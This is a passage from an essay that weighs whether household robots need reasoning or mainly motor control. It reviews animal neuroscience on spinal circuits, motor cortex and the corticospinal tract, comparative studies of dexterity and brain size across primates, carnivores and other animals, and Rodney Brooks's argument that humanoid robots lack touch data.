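One theory of how the cord manages this involves force fields. A force field here is a map that gives, for each position of the foot, the direction and size of the force that the leg muscles produce. Electrical stimulation at one spot in the cord produces one such map, and two maps can combine by simple addition:

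F(x) = c₁F₁(x) + c₂F₂(x),

where x is the position of the foot, F₁ and F₂ are the two maps, and c₁ and c₂ set how strongly each is active. A few maps with adjustable strengths can produce a large range of movements. Kargo and Giszter (2000), in *Rapid Correction of Aimed Movements by Summation of Force-Field Primitives*, tested whether frogs really move in this way by putting obstacles in the path of the wiping leg. The frogs corrected the movement while it was under way, and the correction acted like one more force field added to those already in use.

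So a spinal cord without a brain can aim a limb that has more joints than the task requires. But the task is very narrow, because the frog only wipes irritated spots on its own skin, not other objects.

An octopus arm looks harder to control than a frog's leg because it has no joints and can bend anywhere. In experiments reported in 2001, Sumbre and colleagues cut the nerve connection between the arm and the brain. When they touched the arm or stimulated its nerve cord electrically, it extended almost exactly as it does in an intact octopus. They concluded that the basic program for the movement is in the arm itself, so the brain does not have to control every point along it. The experiments covered only extension, and an arm disconnected from the brain does not choose what to reach for.

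### Walking without a forebrain

Early in the twentieth century, many physiologists, most influentially Charles Sherrington, thought of walking as a chain of reflexes, in which the sensations from one movement trigger the next. Calabrese and Marder (2026), in *Blue plaque review series*, recount how Thomas Graham Brown, who worked in Sherrington's laboratory, contradicted this idea with an experiment published in 1911. Graham Brown cut the nerves that carry sensation from a cat's hind legs and disabled all the leg muscles except one opposing pair at the ankle. When he then cut the spinal cord, the two muscles began to contract in turn, as they do in stepping. His recordings scarcely differed from those he made with sensation intact.

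He proposed that the cord contains one group of neurons for bending the leg and another for straightening it, and that each inhibits the other. This explains why the two actions don't happen together, but it can't produce a rhythm alone, because whichever group started first might stay active. The active group also has to weaken, for example by tiring, so that the other can take over. Researchers now call a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input a *central pattern generator*. They have worked out several in invertebrates, but according to Calabrese and Marder, the groups of cells that produce stepping in mammals remain hard to identify.

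Graham Brown thought sensation adjusted a rhythm that already existed. The rhythm alone might be enough for a cat on an even surface, he thought, but a cat stalking prey over rough ground would need reflexes to adapt each step. In 1961 Donald Wilson found something similar in locusts. Locusts with no sensation from their wings still flapped in a coordinated way when he blew air at their heads, but more slowly than normal.

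Later experiments showed that a cat can be made to walk after a cut separates its brainstem and spinal cord from its forebrain, which includes the cortex. Such a cat is called decerebrate. *Anatomical Location of the Mesencephalic Locomotor Region* (Sherman, Fuller and colleagues, 2015) credits Shik and colleagues with discovering in 1966 that electrically stimulating one region of the midbrain makes a decerebrate cat walk. The region is only about a millimetre across. The review *The Mesencephalic Locomotor Region* reports that many of the same principles appear to hold from lampreys to humans.

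*Simultaneous bidirectional hindlimb locomotion in decerebrate cats* (Lyakhovetskii, Merkulyeva and colleagues, 2021) describes a more demanding test, on a treadmill whose two belts ran in opposite directions at 0.45 metres per second. One hind leg had to step forwards while the other stepped backwards, as a cat might do briefly when turning on the spot. The researchers stimulated the lower spinal cord with five weak pulses a second, and all seven cats began stepping in both directions within about two seconds. The forward steps were about 11 cm long and the backward ones about 6.5 cm, close to their lengths when both legs walked the same way. When the researchers cooled one cat's spinal cord enough to block commands from the brainstem, the cat could still do the task, though less well.

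The same study also shows the limits of this kind of walking. A rigid frame held each cat's head, spine and pelvis while its front legs hung in the air, so it never had to balance. No bout lasted more than 30 seconds. When the researchers stopped one belt, only two of the four cats they tested kept their legs coordinated. The electrode made the cats walk in place, so they needed no reason of their own to walk.

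People seem to have related circuits. *Automaticity of walking*, a review for rehabilitation researchers, describes experiments by Dimitrijevic and colleagues in which spinal stimulation produced stepping-like leg movements in adults with complete spinal cord injuries. Such movements are still far short of walking. All this evidence concerns the lowest layer of a household robot's table-clearing job, and it suggests that coordinating the legs mostly requires good rhythm and quick correction.

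### Growing up without a cortex

Animals with a brainstem but no cortex can do much more if they have time to recover and are not fixed to a frame. In 1976 Bjursten and colleagues described cats that had lived without a cerebral cortex since infancy. The cats moved about purposefully and found their way by sight and touch.

In the 1970s and 1980s, several groups removed the cortex and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, from young rats. These rats could build nests, forage and return to where they had started, according to the review *Space and Memory (Far) Beyond the Hippocampus*. They also learned complex spatial tasks if the experimenters kept them from making mistakes along the way. Oakley trained normal rats and rats missing 98.8% of their neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, to run through an apparatus for food. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* reports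 that the two groups needed about the same number of trials to complete the preliminary training.

*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) describes how these rats feed, groom, swim and fight, but often at the wrong time or in the wrong place. It also concludes that learning about places and contexts requires an intact cortex, which seems to conflict with the spatial tasks that the other review mentions. Both reviews may be right if the rats could learn only when the experimenters had removed the chance of error. Either way, the rats had trouble fitting their actions to the situation. A household robot with the same problem might run a dishwasher correctly but put in a hand-painted bowl that should be washed by hand.

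### A skill that outlives the cortex that taught it

Most of the movements described so far were also made by the animals' ancestors. Loading a dishwasher has no such evolutionary history, so learned skills are a better comparison for it. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard expected learned skills to depend on the motor cortex, the part of the cortex most directly involved in movement.

In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) designed a task for rats that required precise timing but no dexterity. To get water, a thirsty rat had to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. According to Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015), the researchers first rewarded a wide range of intervals, then gradually narrowed the range over 10,000 to 15,000 trials. Each rat developed its own way of filling the time between presses, such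 as scratching the wall, and then repeated those movements almost identically every time.

The researchers next destroyed the motor cortex of the trained rats. On the first day back, the rats performed the task as before, with the same odd movements. But rats that lost their motor cortex before training never learned the task, even after many months. They pressed the lever normally, but their timing stayed variable. In a lecture, Ölveczky (2015) said this comparison included 15 intact and 11 lesioned rats. He suggests that the motor cortex trains older circuits beneath it, which can take over once the movement has become consistent.

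The striatum, a structure below the cortex that helps to select and learn actions, is part of what takes over. In a follow-up, *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, the researchers damaged the movement-related part of the striatum in rats before training, and none of those rats learned the timed presses in 30,000 trials. *Basal Ganglia Switches Neural Codes for Learned vs. Innate Skills*, from Neuroscience News, reports that damage to the same part after training also badly impaired the learned task but did not change walking or grooming.

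A household robot could manage with only the second half of this arrangement, performing a learned skill, if its surroundings never changed, as when pressing a lever in a box. A company could do the expensive learning once, on its own computers, and ship the skill to every kitchen, much as Sunday ships one folding model to many homes. But homes do change, and the next experiment tested what happens when the required sequence changes too.

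### When the order keeps changing

Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024), in *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, rewarded rats for pressing three levers in a set order. Six rats practised one sequence until it was automatic. Another seven had to follow lights that showed which lever came next, or repeat from memory the sequence the lights had just shown. Their required sequence changed every six trials.

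After losing their motor cortex, five of the six rats with one fixed sequence returned to their old level within days. The sixth had always used a contorted posture to reach the levers, which the researchers suspect took more dexterity than the others' movements. The rats that followed changing sequences dropped to chance, and another month of training did not restore their performance. Chance is about 8%, because a rat that never presses the same lever twice in a row has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible sequences.

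Clumsiness does not explain the failure. The rats could still press individual levers, and barriers between the levers made them turn their whole body towards the one they wanted. In most of their errors, they turned to the wrong lever and pressed it.

The seven rats in the flexible task had also practised one fixed sequence in separate sessions. They knew it as well as the other group did, but after the lesion they lost it too. The researchers propose that circuits below the cortex learn what to do next from what the animal has just done. These circuits can store the link if action A always leads to B, but if A sometimes leads to C, the animal needs further information at that point, which the cortex supplies.

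Housework is mostly like the second case. After picking up a plate, a robot may have to scrape it, rinse it, rack it or put it back on the table. Nearly every chore uses the same few actions in varying order. If the explanation from rats carries over, a robot could not do housework by replaying fixed routines. Dennett made the same point about insects and stock situations. But all the rats needed in addition to such routines was to know which light was on.

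### Silencing the cortex for a few seconds

The lever tasks require little skill with the paws. In *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*, Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015) studied a task closer to picking up cutlery. Mice with their heads held still learned to reach for a food pellet, grab it and bring it to their mouths. After about 15 sessions, they typically succeeded in 74% of trials.

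The researchers switched the cortex off briefly instead of destroying it. They used mice whose inhibitory neurons respond to light, so a laser shone through the skull activated those neurons and suppressed the cells around them. The mice started to reach in 3,675 of 3,692 trials without the laser, but in only 35 of 459 when it suppressed the motor and touch area on the side of the brain opposite the reaching paw. If the laser came on during a reach, the paw froze after a short delay, often partway to the pellet. But the mice could still groom, lick and chew, and some chewing movements used similar muscles in the paw.

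When the laser turned off, the mice reached at once, even if there was no pellet. This happened only in mice that had learned the task and were hungry. The result suggests that the cortex stored something like a command for the whole action.

This seems to contradict the result from Ölveczky's rats, where a trained skill survived. At least three things could explain the difference.

- Grabbing a pellet needs more of the hand than pressing a lever does. Ölveczky himself told Harvard Gazette that many mammals, including people, need the motor cortex for fine, dexterous movement, and he treats this as a separate matter from storing a sequence.
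- An animal with a permanent lesion has time to find another way of doing the task, while an animal under a laser has none. *Light Up the Brain*, a review of the laser technique, gives this as a reason why the two kinds of study can disagree.
- The animals may have differed in how much practice they had. When another group trained mice on a foreleg task for months, silencing the motor cortex disrupted the movement early and midway through training but not late.

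These reasons are compatible, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes. But they suggest that it is a mistake to ask whether "skilled movement" as a whole needs the cortex.

### Independent fingers

Monkeys and people have a large set of nerve fibres that run from the cortex through the pyramidal tract to the spinal cord and give fine control of single fingers. Rats mostly lack these fibres. In 1968 Lawrence and Kuypers cut the tract on both sides in rhesus monkeys. The animals recovered much of their movement, including independent use of their limbs, but they moved more slowly and tired sooner. They never regained the ability to move their fingers independently, so they had to pick up food with the whole hand.

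Gindrat and Wyss (2025) report in *Behavioral and Connectional Neuroplasticity in M1 Lesion Adult Macaque Monkeys* that adult macaques lose manual dexterity after damage to the hand area of the motor cortex and recover only part of it. Mizes and colleagues call the loss of separate finger movements the most consistent effect of motor cortex damage.

The table compares these results with parts of a chore. The comparisons are loose because no one has tested these animals on housework.

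| Movement | Animals | Without the motor cortex or its fibres | Similar part of a chore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, grooming | Cats, rats | Survives | Crossing the kitchen |
| A practised routine that never varies | Rats | Survives | Starting the same machine every day |
| The same routine, not yet learned | Rats | Rats never learn it | Starting an unfamiliar machine |
| A sequence that depends on changing signals | Rats | Falls to chance | Sorting a mixed pile of dishes |
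| Reaching for a small object and grabbing it | Mice | Stops if the loss is sudden | Picking up a fork |
| Moving fingers independently | Monkeys | Disappears, or recovers only in part | Doing up a button |

### Why needing cortex is different from needing reasoning

Someone who agrees with Greene could point to the lower half of the table. Animals that lose the motor cortex lose the ability to handle small objects and changing sequences, and housework is full of both. People also use the cortex to reason, so housework might seem to need reasoning after all.

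The trouble with this argument is that separate areas of the cortex process sight, sound and touch, and losing one area can leave another working normally. When Guo and colleagues suppressed an area at the front of the cortex, their mice still started to reach in all 124 trials, and with the visual area suppressed, they did so in 122 of 124. To reach, the mice needed one particular area, the one concerned with movement and touch.

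The monkeys are an even clearer case, because Lawrence and Kuypers cut the fibres that leave the cortex but left the cortex itself in place. The monkeys lost the dexterity of their fingers but presumably kept whatever reasoning they had. The cats and rats without a cortex, by contrast, kept much of their movement after losing any reasoning that needs a cortex.

Mizes and colleagues also built a simple neural network model of the three-lever task. One part stood for the motor cortex and received the signals from the lights. Another stood for the striatum and received the cortical part's output and information about recent movement, but no signals from the lights. When the researchers switched off the cortical part, a network trained only on the fixed sequence kept it and one trained only on flexible sequences lost them, as the rats did. A network trained on both lost both. Nothing in these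 networks is what anyone would call reasoning. They needed the cortical part for flexible sequences because information about the lights arrived there. A robot policy that receives camera images and an instruction has the same kind of information, whether or not it can reason.

However, none of these animals had human-level intelligence to begin with, so the experiments cannot show that it is unnecessary for things only people do. They separate motor control from reasoning quite well, but they provide almost no evidence about how to interpret an instruction like "the good plates, but not the wedding ones".

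### A match and a numb fingertip

The hand also needs touch, which is different from reasoning. Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and the same task takes her about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to take a match from the box and cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, but eventually gets hold of another from the box and lights it.

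This comparison covers only one person and one task, but it is unusually useful for judging whether AGI would be enough for housework. The woman had human intelligence both times, and it did not prevent the fumbling. It did help her cope, since she made the job easier by straightening the matches. She could also still feel with the rest of her hand and sense force through her muscles, so a robot with no sense of touch would be worse off than she was. She did light the match, though, and few owners would mind if a robot took four times as long as a person to load a dishwasher overnight, provided that it did not break the glasses.

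Brooks reports that Johansson estimated in early work that the hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. One type, the Meissner corpuscle, detects the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip before a wet glass falls. Other sensors respond to skin stretch, muscle length and tension in the tendons.

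### Brooks's argument from touch

Brooks, who built the can-collecting robot Herbert, uses this evidence to argue that companies are training humanoid robots on the wrong data. According to Edwards (2025), in *Pioneering roboticist Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills*, Brooks claims that today's approaches will not deliver human-level dexterity "on useful timelines". This leaves open the possibility that machines could eventually become dexterous.

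He starts with the companies' reasoning. Researchers have worked on robot arms and hands for more than 65 years, but mathematical methods have never produced anything like human dexterity. Meanwhile, neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from large collections of examples. It therefore seems natural to collect many examples of people using their hands and train a network on them.

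Brooks replies that in all three successes, engineers first decided how to prepare the data. Speech systems typically cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands, using methods that grew out of work on telephones. Image networks keep neighbouring pixels together and look for the same pattern everywhere in the picture, a design that goes back to studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models break text into common pieces of words and give each piece a position in a space where related pieces lie close together. People had developed ways to record and transmit speech, pictures and writing long before anyone trained a network on them.

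There is no comparable way to record, transmit and replay what a hand feels. Because human dexterity depends on touch, he concludes that a network that learns only from video lacks information it needs, and that more video will not supply it.

He also suggests, more tentatively, from experience and some touch research, that people often follow a plan for the hand and use touch to adjust it as they go, whereas a standard policy goes straight from sensation to action. His suggestion resembles Graham Brown's account of the cat, whose spinal cord supplies a rhythm that sensation adapts to the ground. If people do control their hands this way, a robot must learn both the plans and how touch should alter them. He expects the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

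The argument about preparing data is weaker than the one about missing information. Three successes that used human designs do not show that a fourth must, and the comparison leaves out failures. Video does miss information, because two grips that look the same can press with different force, but how much this matters depends on the chore. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who wrote the household challenges, on the limits of learning from human demonstrations: no sense of force at the wrist, little control of separate fingers, no touch, and a precision of perhaps one to three centimetres. Holson also pointed out that folding towels and T-shirts works despite these limits. The robot can pinch and pull, and its camera can show whether the grip is good. One of his harder tasks is for a robot to clean peanut butter off its own hand.

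The argument is also not an objection to learning in general. Brooks praises an experiment by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed to it. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records touch when it meets an object, and the wearer feels some of the force at the joints. Such data could supply some of the information that video lacks. An Oxford robotics researcher argues similarly in the University of Oxford's *The science of human touch* that robots have relied on cameras and laser sensors while avoiding contact, and that machines that rarely touch the world cannot become as competent in it as people.

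### The case for cameras and more data

The companies that Brooks criticises made their case in announcements that predate his essay. Figure, an American humanoid maker, argues that a humanoid can learn directly from everyday video of people because it sees from about the same height as a person and has similar joints. It says older training methods required expensive demonstrations, hand-written programs or staged rooms that leave out the mess of real life. Tesla has moved away from motion-capture suits and teleoperation for training its Optimus robot. Its workers now wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. Christian Hubicki, who directs a robotics laboratory in Florida, said the several camera angles probably capture details such as the positions of joints and fingers.

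This is a reasonable argument about variety. Video from thousands of homes will include far more kinds of cup, cupboard and clutter than any laboratory could stage, and the experiments in the first section suggest that Sunday's narrow folding model lacked variety. But Hubicki's comment about where the fingers are doesn't address Brooks's objection, which is about how hard they press.

Video could still teach a robot about force, especially with soft or sturdy things, because force often leaves visible traces. A sponge flattens, a shirt wrinkles and a slipping glass moves. After the video training, the robot can also measure the effort of its own motors and practise until it learns how much is too much. But with a wine glass, the visible sign of too much force may be that the glass has broken, and when a hand holds a match between two fingers, it hides the contact from the camera.

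## Comparisons of object handling and brain size across species

Biologists have compared species to see whether animals that are good with objects also tend to have large brains or do well on cognitive tests. If they always did, that would suggest that skilled hands require general cognition, perhaps in robots too. Biologists have looked for this link in both primates and carnivores, but have found it only in primates.

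### Primates at mealtimes

For *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* (2016), Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues watched adults of 36 primate species eating in zoos for a total of 112 hours. They sorted the animals' food handling into eight categories, based on whether an animal used one hand or two, moved its hands together or separately, moved its fingers together or separately, and handled one object or two.

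The researchers tested whether the categories of object handling formed a ladder, so that a species seen on one rung had also been seen on every rung below it. They did not decide beforehand which categories were harder. The pattern held exactly for 86% of the species. Grabbing food with one whole hand is near the bottom of the ladder, and working on two objects at once, such as a stick and a fruit, is at the top. Each species' score was the average, across all feeding bouts, of the highest rung an animal reached in each bout.

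Their best model for predicting the score was

score = constant + 1.29 ln(brain) − 0.55 ln(body) + 0.95 T,

where "brain" is the volume of the braincase, "body" is body mass, and T is 0 for species that live in trees, 1 for those that live mainly on the ground and 0.5 for those in between. Doubling the size of the brain while keeping the body the same adds 1.29 × ln 2, or about 0.9 of a rung. The standard error allows anything from about 0.4 to 1.4. Living on the ground, where an animal doesn't need its hands to hold on, makes about as much difference as doubling the brain. The model accounted for 73% of the variation among 34 species, against 57% for a model without brain size.

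The scores also rose with performance on cognitive tests. Measures of primate cognition from two earlier compilations accounted for 55% of the variation in handling among 15 genera and 40% among 19. In the larger compilation, Reader and colleagues counted tool use and the extraction of hidden food as signs of cognition, so that correlation probably arises partly because the two measures cover some of the same behavior. Heldstab and her colleagues also observed people eating in a University of Zurich cafeteria. The diners scored 5.40, higher than any other species and above the 4.98 predicted for a human-sized brain from the trend in other primates.

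In *When ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny*, Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2020) later studied how young primates acquire these skills. They recorded more than 10,000 feeding bouts by 128 captive primates of 36 species over seven years. The infants first grasped with one whole hand, then used both hands in the same way, then used each hand differently. Separate finger movements came next, first with one hand and then with both, and handling several objects came last. Every species except the silvery gibbon followed this sequence, as did 82% of the individuals. This order is almost the same as the ladder for adults.

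Species with larger brains took longer to reach adult skill. By the fitted slope, a species with a brain twice as large took about one and a half times as long, mainly because its infants started later. Once they started, they progressed at about the same pace as infants of other species. Heldstab and colleagues infer that complex hand skills depend on simpler ones and cannot evolve as separate modules. That would explain why few species have them, since only an animal with a long, safe childhood has time to learn them. An engineer can copy a trained policy from one robot to the next, so the time animals take to learn is a poor guide to what a robot needs.

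Studies of bones give a similar result and can include extinct species. Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand*, measured 95 living and fossil primates and found that those with longer thumbs relative to their fingers had larger brains. The relationship remained when they left out humans and our extinct relatives. Longer thumbs went with a larger neocortex but not with a larger cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The researchers found no difference in thumb length between species that use tools and species that don't.

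None of these measures shows how well an animal does a job. The zoo scores record which hand movements it makes, and a long thumb only makes those movements more likely. But the link with brain size in primates appears in both behaviour and anatomy, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk in one scoring method.

### Carnivores and their paws

Iwaniuk, Pellis and Whishaw looked for the same link in carnivores in 1999 and did not find it. *The evolution of skilled forelimb movements in carnivorans* (Iwaniuk, 2000) presents a fuller version of the study, comparing 41 species filmed while eating. Iwaniuk scored each species on 20 items, including how far it could rotate its lower forelimb, whether it could pick food up with one paw, and whether its digits moved independently.

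Large animals have large brains, so he first worked out how much each brain differed from the size expected for the animal's weight:

r = log₁₀(brain) − [0.605 log₁₀(body) − 0.711].

An r of zero means the brain is as large as expected. He then compared r with dexterity and found that relative brain size explained less than 2% of the variation in dexterity, whether he looked at the shoulder and arm, the paw or the whole limb. He had figures for the neocortex in only 11 species, and these showed no relationship either.

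The Asiatic black bear's brain is about 50% larger than expected and the American black bear's is about 16% smaller, yet the two species have the same dexterity score. The cheetah and the binturong, a tree-climbing relative of civets, both have brains about a quarter smaller than expected. The binturong picks up and turns most of its food, while the cheetah hardly uses its paws except to run and catch prey.

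Diet and ancestry predicted dexterity better than brain size did. Species that specialised more in hunting vertebrates were less skilled with their paws, and the branch that includes dogs, bears and raccoons scored higher than the one that includes cats and hyenas. Iwaniuk suggests that extra skill can come from new connections between existing parts of the nervous system, without a change in overall size.

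Problem-solving ability and dexterity also seem to be separate in carnivores. Researchers gave zoo carnivores of 39 species a closed puzzle box with food inside, and 35% of the animals opened it. Species with larger brains for their body size did better, but more dexterous species did not.

### Why the correlations are hard to read

Suppose that ten species of ape inherit a large brain and nimble fingers from one ancestor, while ten species of mongoose inherit neither. A graph of all twenty would show a strong correlation, although the two traits may have changed together only once, and perhaps by chance. Researchers deal with this by using the species' family tree. Iwaniuk compared close relatives to see whether the one with the larger brain was also more dexterous. The primate studies used regressions adjusted for how closely the species are related. Both methods help, but the number of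 independent evolutionary changes is still smaller than the number of species.

Deaner (2000), in *Comparative tests of primate cognition*, showed that different ways of correcting brain size for body size can also lead to different results from the same primates.

Hand anatomy also complicates the comparison. Gibbons swing from branches by long fingers that work like hooks, and both gibbon species in the zoo studies handled food less skilfully than their brain size predicts. But anatomy does not fully explain differences in skill. Aye-ayes, large-brained lemurs with very long, thin fingers, use their thumbs to hold food in ways that other lemurs do not. Iwaniuk, Pellis and Whishaw compared the paws of 33 carnivores in *Are long digits correlated with high forepaw dexterity?* and found that the proportions of the digits did not predict skill. *Manual dexterity of mice during food-handling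 involves the thumb* describes how mice hold food with the help of a thumb about half a millimetre long.

Diet can also increase both brain size and hand skill without either causing the other. An animal that eats nuts, hidden grubs and other seasonal foods may need a good memory to find its food and nimble hands to get at it. Heldstab's primate study found no effect of diet quality, but it measured quality mostly by energy and fibre, which only roughly indicate how hard a food is to open.

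Finally, total brain size may be too coarse a measure, because it could easily hide the enlargement of a single region. *Between-species variation in neocortical sulcal anatomy of the carnivoran brain* maps the folds of the cortex in 26 kinds of carnivore. Raccoons, coatis and small-clawed otters, which all use their paws heavily, have an enlarged region around one fold, the postcruciate sulcus. In the accompanying statistics, *Effects of forepaw dexterity and sociality*, dexterity explains roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation in this fold's relative length that remains after accounting for sociality. The species with the most developed folds mostly belong to one branch of the carnivore family tree, so ancestry could be part of the reason, although the ferret is on the same branch and lacks the fold.

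The carnivore results show that a mammal can gain considerable skill with its paws without a generally larger brain. They don't refute the primate results, but the correlation in primates may reflect something particular to primates. Heldstab and her colleagues suggest that primates started with a forelimb adapted for grasping, whereas the structure of the paw may have limited carnivores' dexterity.

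### The connection from cortex to hand

A more specific explanation is that dexterity depends on the corticospinal tract, the fibres from cortex to spinal cord that monkeys need to move their fingers separately. In the 1970s and 1980s, Heffner and Masterton compared 69 mammals and concluded that animals were more dexterous the longer these fibres were and the deeper they reached into the grey matter of the cord.

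Their evidence had two weaknesses. They rated dexterity by the shape of the hand, which according to Iwaniuk overrates raccoons and underrates kangaroos. Iwaniuk, Pellis and Whishaw also re-analysed the data in *Is digital dexterity really related to corticospinal projections?* and found that the large share of primates in the sample had affected the result. After they corrected for ancestry, the depth of the fibres no longer mattered, and the length of the fibres was related to only two of the four behaviours tested, finger dexterity and hand-eye coordination.

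Since then, the case has relied less on correlations. In most mammals, corticospinal fibres act on the muscles through intermediate cells in the spinal cord. In dexterous primates, some of these fibres connect directly to the motor neurons that drive the muscles, particularly the hand muscles. *Recent advances in our understanding of the primate corticospinal system* (Lemon, 2019) describes this as a way to bypass the more rigid circuits of the cord. Macaques can learn to pick up small objects between finger and thumb almost every time, while trained rats and mice often grasp a food pellet in only 50 to 60% of attempts.

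Mice are born with these direct connections but soon lose them. Lemon reports that Gu and colleagues altered a gene so that the connections survived into adulthood, without changing the other pathways from the brain. After training, the altered mice were better at grasping pellets than ordinary mice. Because the researchers changed the wiring themselves, differences in ancestry or diet cannot explain the result.

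*Evolutionary expansion of the corticospinal system is linked to dexterity* (Tyssowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared a forest subspecies of North American deer mice that climbs with a prairie subspecies that mostly doesn't. The forest mice have a corticospinal tract about twice as large as the prairie mice's. They also grasped pellets more often and in several ways, while the prairie mice used one fixed scooping movement.

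The researchers then bred hybrids, which mix the genes of the two subspecies. Hybrids with a larger tract did better at crossing a thin rod. Weight, tail length and foot length did not predict their speed, according to The Transmitter's *Arboreal deer mice reveal neural roots of dexterity*. The neurobiologist Eiman Azim, who was not involved, told the magazine that the link between tract size and performance is still only a correlation. Another outside researcher, Madineh Sedigh-Sarvestani, wanted to know about grip strength and joint flexibility.

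A mouse with better connections to its paws presumably reasons about as well as any other mouse, though none of these researchers tested that. For a robot, the comparable improvement would be finer and faster control of the hand rather than a smarter planner.

### Bees, spiders and weaverbirds

Comparisons among mammals leave out most of the range of brain sizes. A bumblebee has around a million neurons, like the honeybee in the earlier estimate of computing power. In 2016 Alem and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London placed artificial flowers containing sugar water under a low, transparent table and attached a string to each flower. To drink, a bee had to pull a flower out by its string.

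The researchers trained bees in steps, moving the flower a little further under the table each time, and 23 of 40 learned to pull the string. Of 110 untrained bees, two solved the task. Others learned by watching a trained bee from behind a clear screen, and the skill then spread through colonies from bee to bee.

When the string was coiled, so that the first tugs did not bring the flower closer, bees without experience of the task failed. Bees that succeeded at the task seem to have learned to repeat whatever movement brought the flower nearer. Bees reach for flowers and handle them with their legs by instinct, and they learn to use string, but the experiment gives no sign that they understood how string works.

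In 2017, Loukola and colleagues gave bees a task further from their normal life, in which they had to move a small ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar water. Bees that watched another bee do this learned better than bees that saw a hidden magnet move the ball. The demonstrators had learned to move the farthest of three balls because the experimenters had fixed the nearer two in place. When all three could move, the observers usually achieved the same result more easily by moving the nearest one. They also succeeded with a ball of a different colour.

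This is transfer in the sense used for robots, though only to another ball on the same platform. The movement also may not have been completely new to the bees, since later experiments at the same university found that bumblebees roll balls without any reward.

Orb-weaving spiders need even less learning. A young spider builds a recognisable web on its first attempt, and spiders raised experimentally in tubes too narrow for a web built normal ones after they were released. The sequence of building steps is innate, but the spider has to adapt it to the twigs or window frame it finds, using its legs to measure distances and feel the tension in the threads. Spiders that have lost a leg can still build webs that catch prey.

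In *Miniaturized orb-weaving spiders* (2007), William Eberhard tested whether a small brain limits precision by comparing the orb webs of species whose weights differed by four to five orders of magnitude. The smallest spiders weighed less than 0.005 milligrams, yet they spaced their threads no less regularly than the larger ones. Much like a good special-purpose robot, a spider with very little brain can therefore build precisely in a new place every day, as long as it builds the same kind of thing each time.

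Nest-weaving birds have to practise. The male African village weaver loops and knots strips of grass into a hanging nest with its beak and feet. In the 1960s, Nicholas and Elsie Collias raised young males without nest material and found that they wove poorly when they were later given some. Young birds with normal experience first handle many kinds of objects, gradually settle on fresh, flexible strips, and build rough nests before they build good ones. Walsh and colleagues later filmed wild southern masked weavers in Botswana and found that individual birds varied their technique from nest to nest and dropped less grass as they gained experience.

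The urge to build and the basic stitches seem to be innate, while the choice of material and the neatness come from practice. The skill works with different branches and grasses, but it produces only one kind of structure. These three animals offer little evidence that handling soft, variable material requires reasoning, and none is an example of an animal using one set of skills for many unrelated jobs.

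### Crows and raccoons

New Caledonian crows, whose brains weigh about 7.5 grams, make hooked and pointed tools from twigs and leaves and use them to pull insects out of holes. When Kenward and colleagues raised four young crows by hand, all of them began to use twigs as tools, including two that had never seen anybody do it, so part of the skill is innate. In 2002, a crow named Betty bent wire into hooks, which looked like pure invention. Researchers later found that wild-caught crows of the same species bend flexible plant stems when they make tools, so bending may not have been new to Betty, although the wire was.

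Behavior in other experiments is harder to explain as natural habit. In 2018 von Bayern and colleagues put food out of reach and gave eight crows short pieces that could be fitted together. Four crows joined two pieces into a tool long enough to reach the food, with no demonstration, and one went on to make tools of three and four parts. Yet Taylor and colleagues found that these crows, like bumblebees, did poorly at pulling up food on a string when they could not see it getting closer. An animal can combine tool parts in a way that looks like engineering and still rely heavily on watching the immediate results of its actions.

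Raccoons have a reputation for clever hands, but their brains are within about 5% of the size expected for their body weight. Iwaniuk attributes much of their skill to flexible shoulders and changes of posture, and says they have less fine control of their digits than people imagine. He also notes that their corticospinal fibres reach deep into the part of the spinal cord that contains the motor neurons. According to Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles*, a count in eight carnivores found that raccoon brains were packed with nerve cells while the much larger brain of the brown bear had surprisingly few, so a comparison based only on brain size will underestimate the raccoon.

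Raccoons handle objects instinctively and quickly learn how particular ones work. H. B. Davis reported in 1907 that his raccoons opened 11 of 13 kinds of fastening in fewer than ten attempts, and coped when he rearranged them. Raccoons did less well when the link between action and result was unfamiliar. In a 2017 experiment by Stanton and colleagues, two of eight raccoons learned, after training, to raise a floating marshmallow by dropping stones into a tube of water. Another tipped the tube over, which the researchers had tried to prevent.

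In 1961, the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described a failure that is more relevant to housework. They had taught a raccoon to pick up a coin and put it in a metal box for a food reward. The raccoon hesitated with one coin but managed. When they asked for two, it spent minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box without letting go, as raccoons do with food. The behavior got worse with practice, and the Brelands abandoned the act. The raccoon was dexterous enough for the task and had already learned it, but an innate habit took over.

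### Animals that have worked in homes

Capuchins have come closer than any other animal to doing household work with their hands, and they are good candidates for it among the smaller monkeys. *Hierarchical object combination and tool use in the great apes* describes a survey of 74 primate species in which only the great apes combined objects in more ways than capuchins. Capuchins also have dense direct connections from the cortex to the motor neurons of the hand, which squirrel monkeys largely lack.

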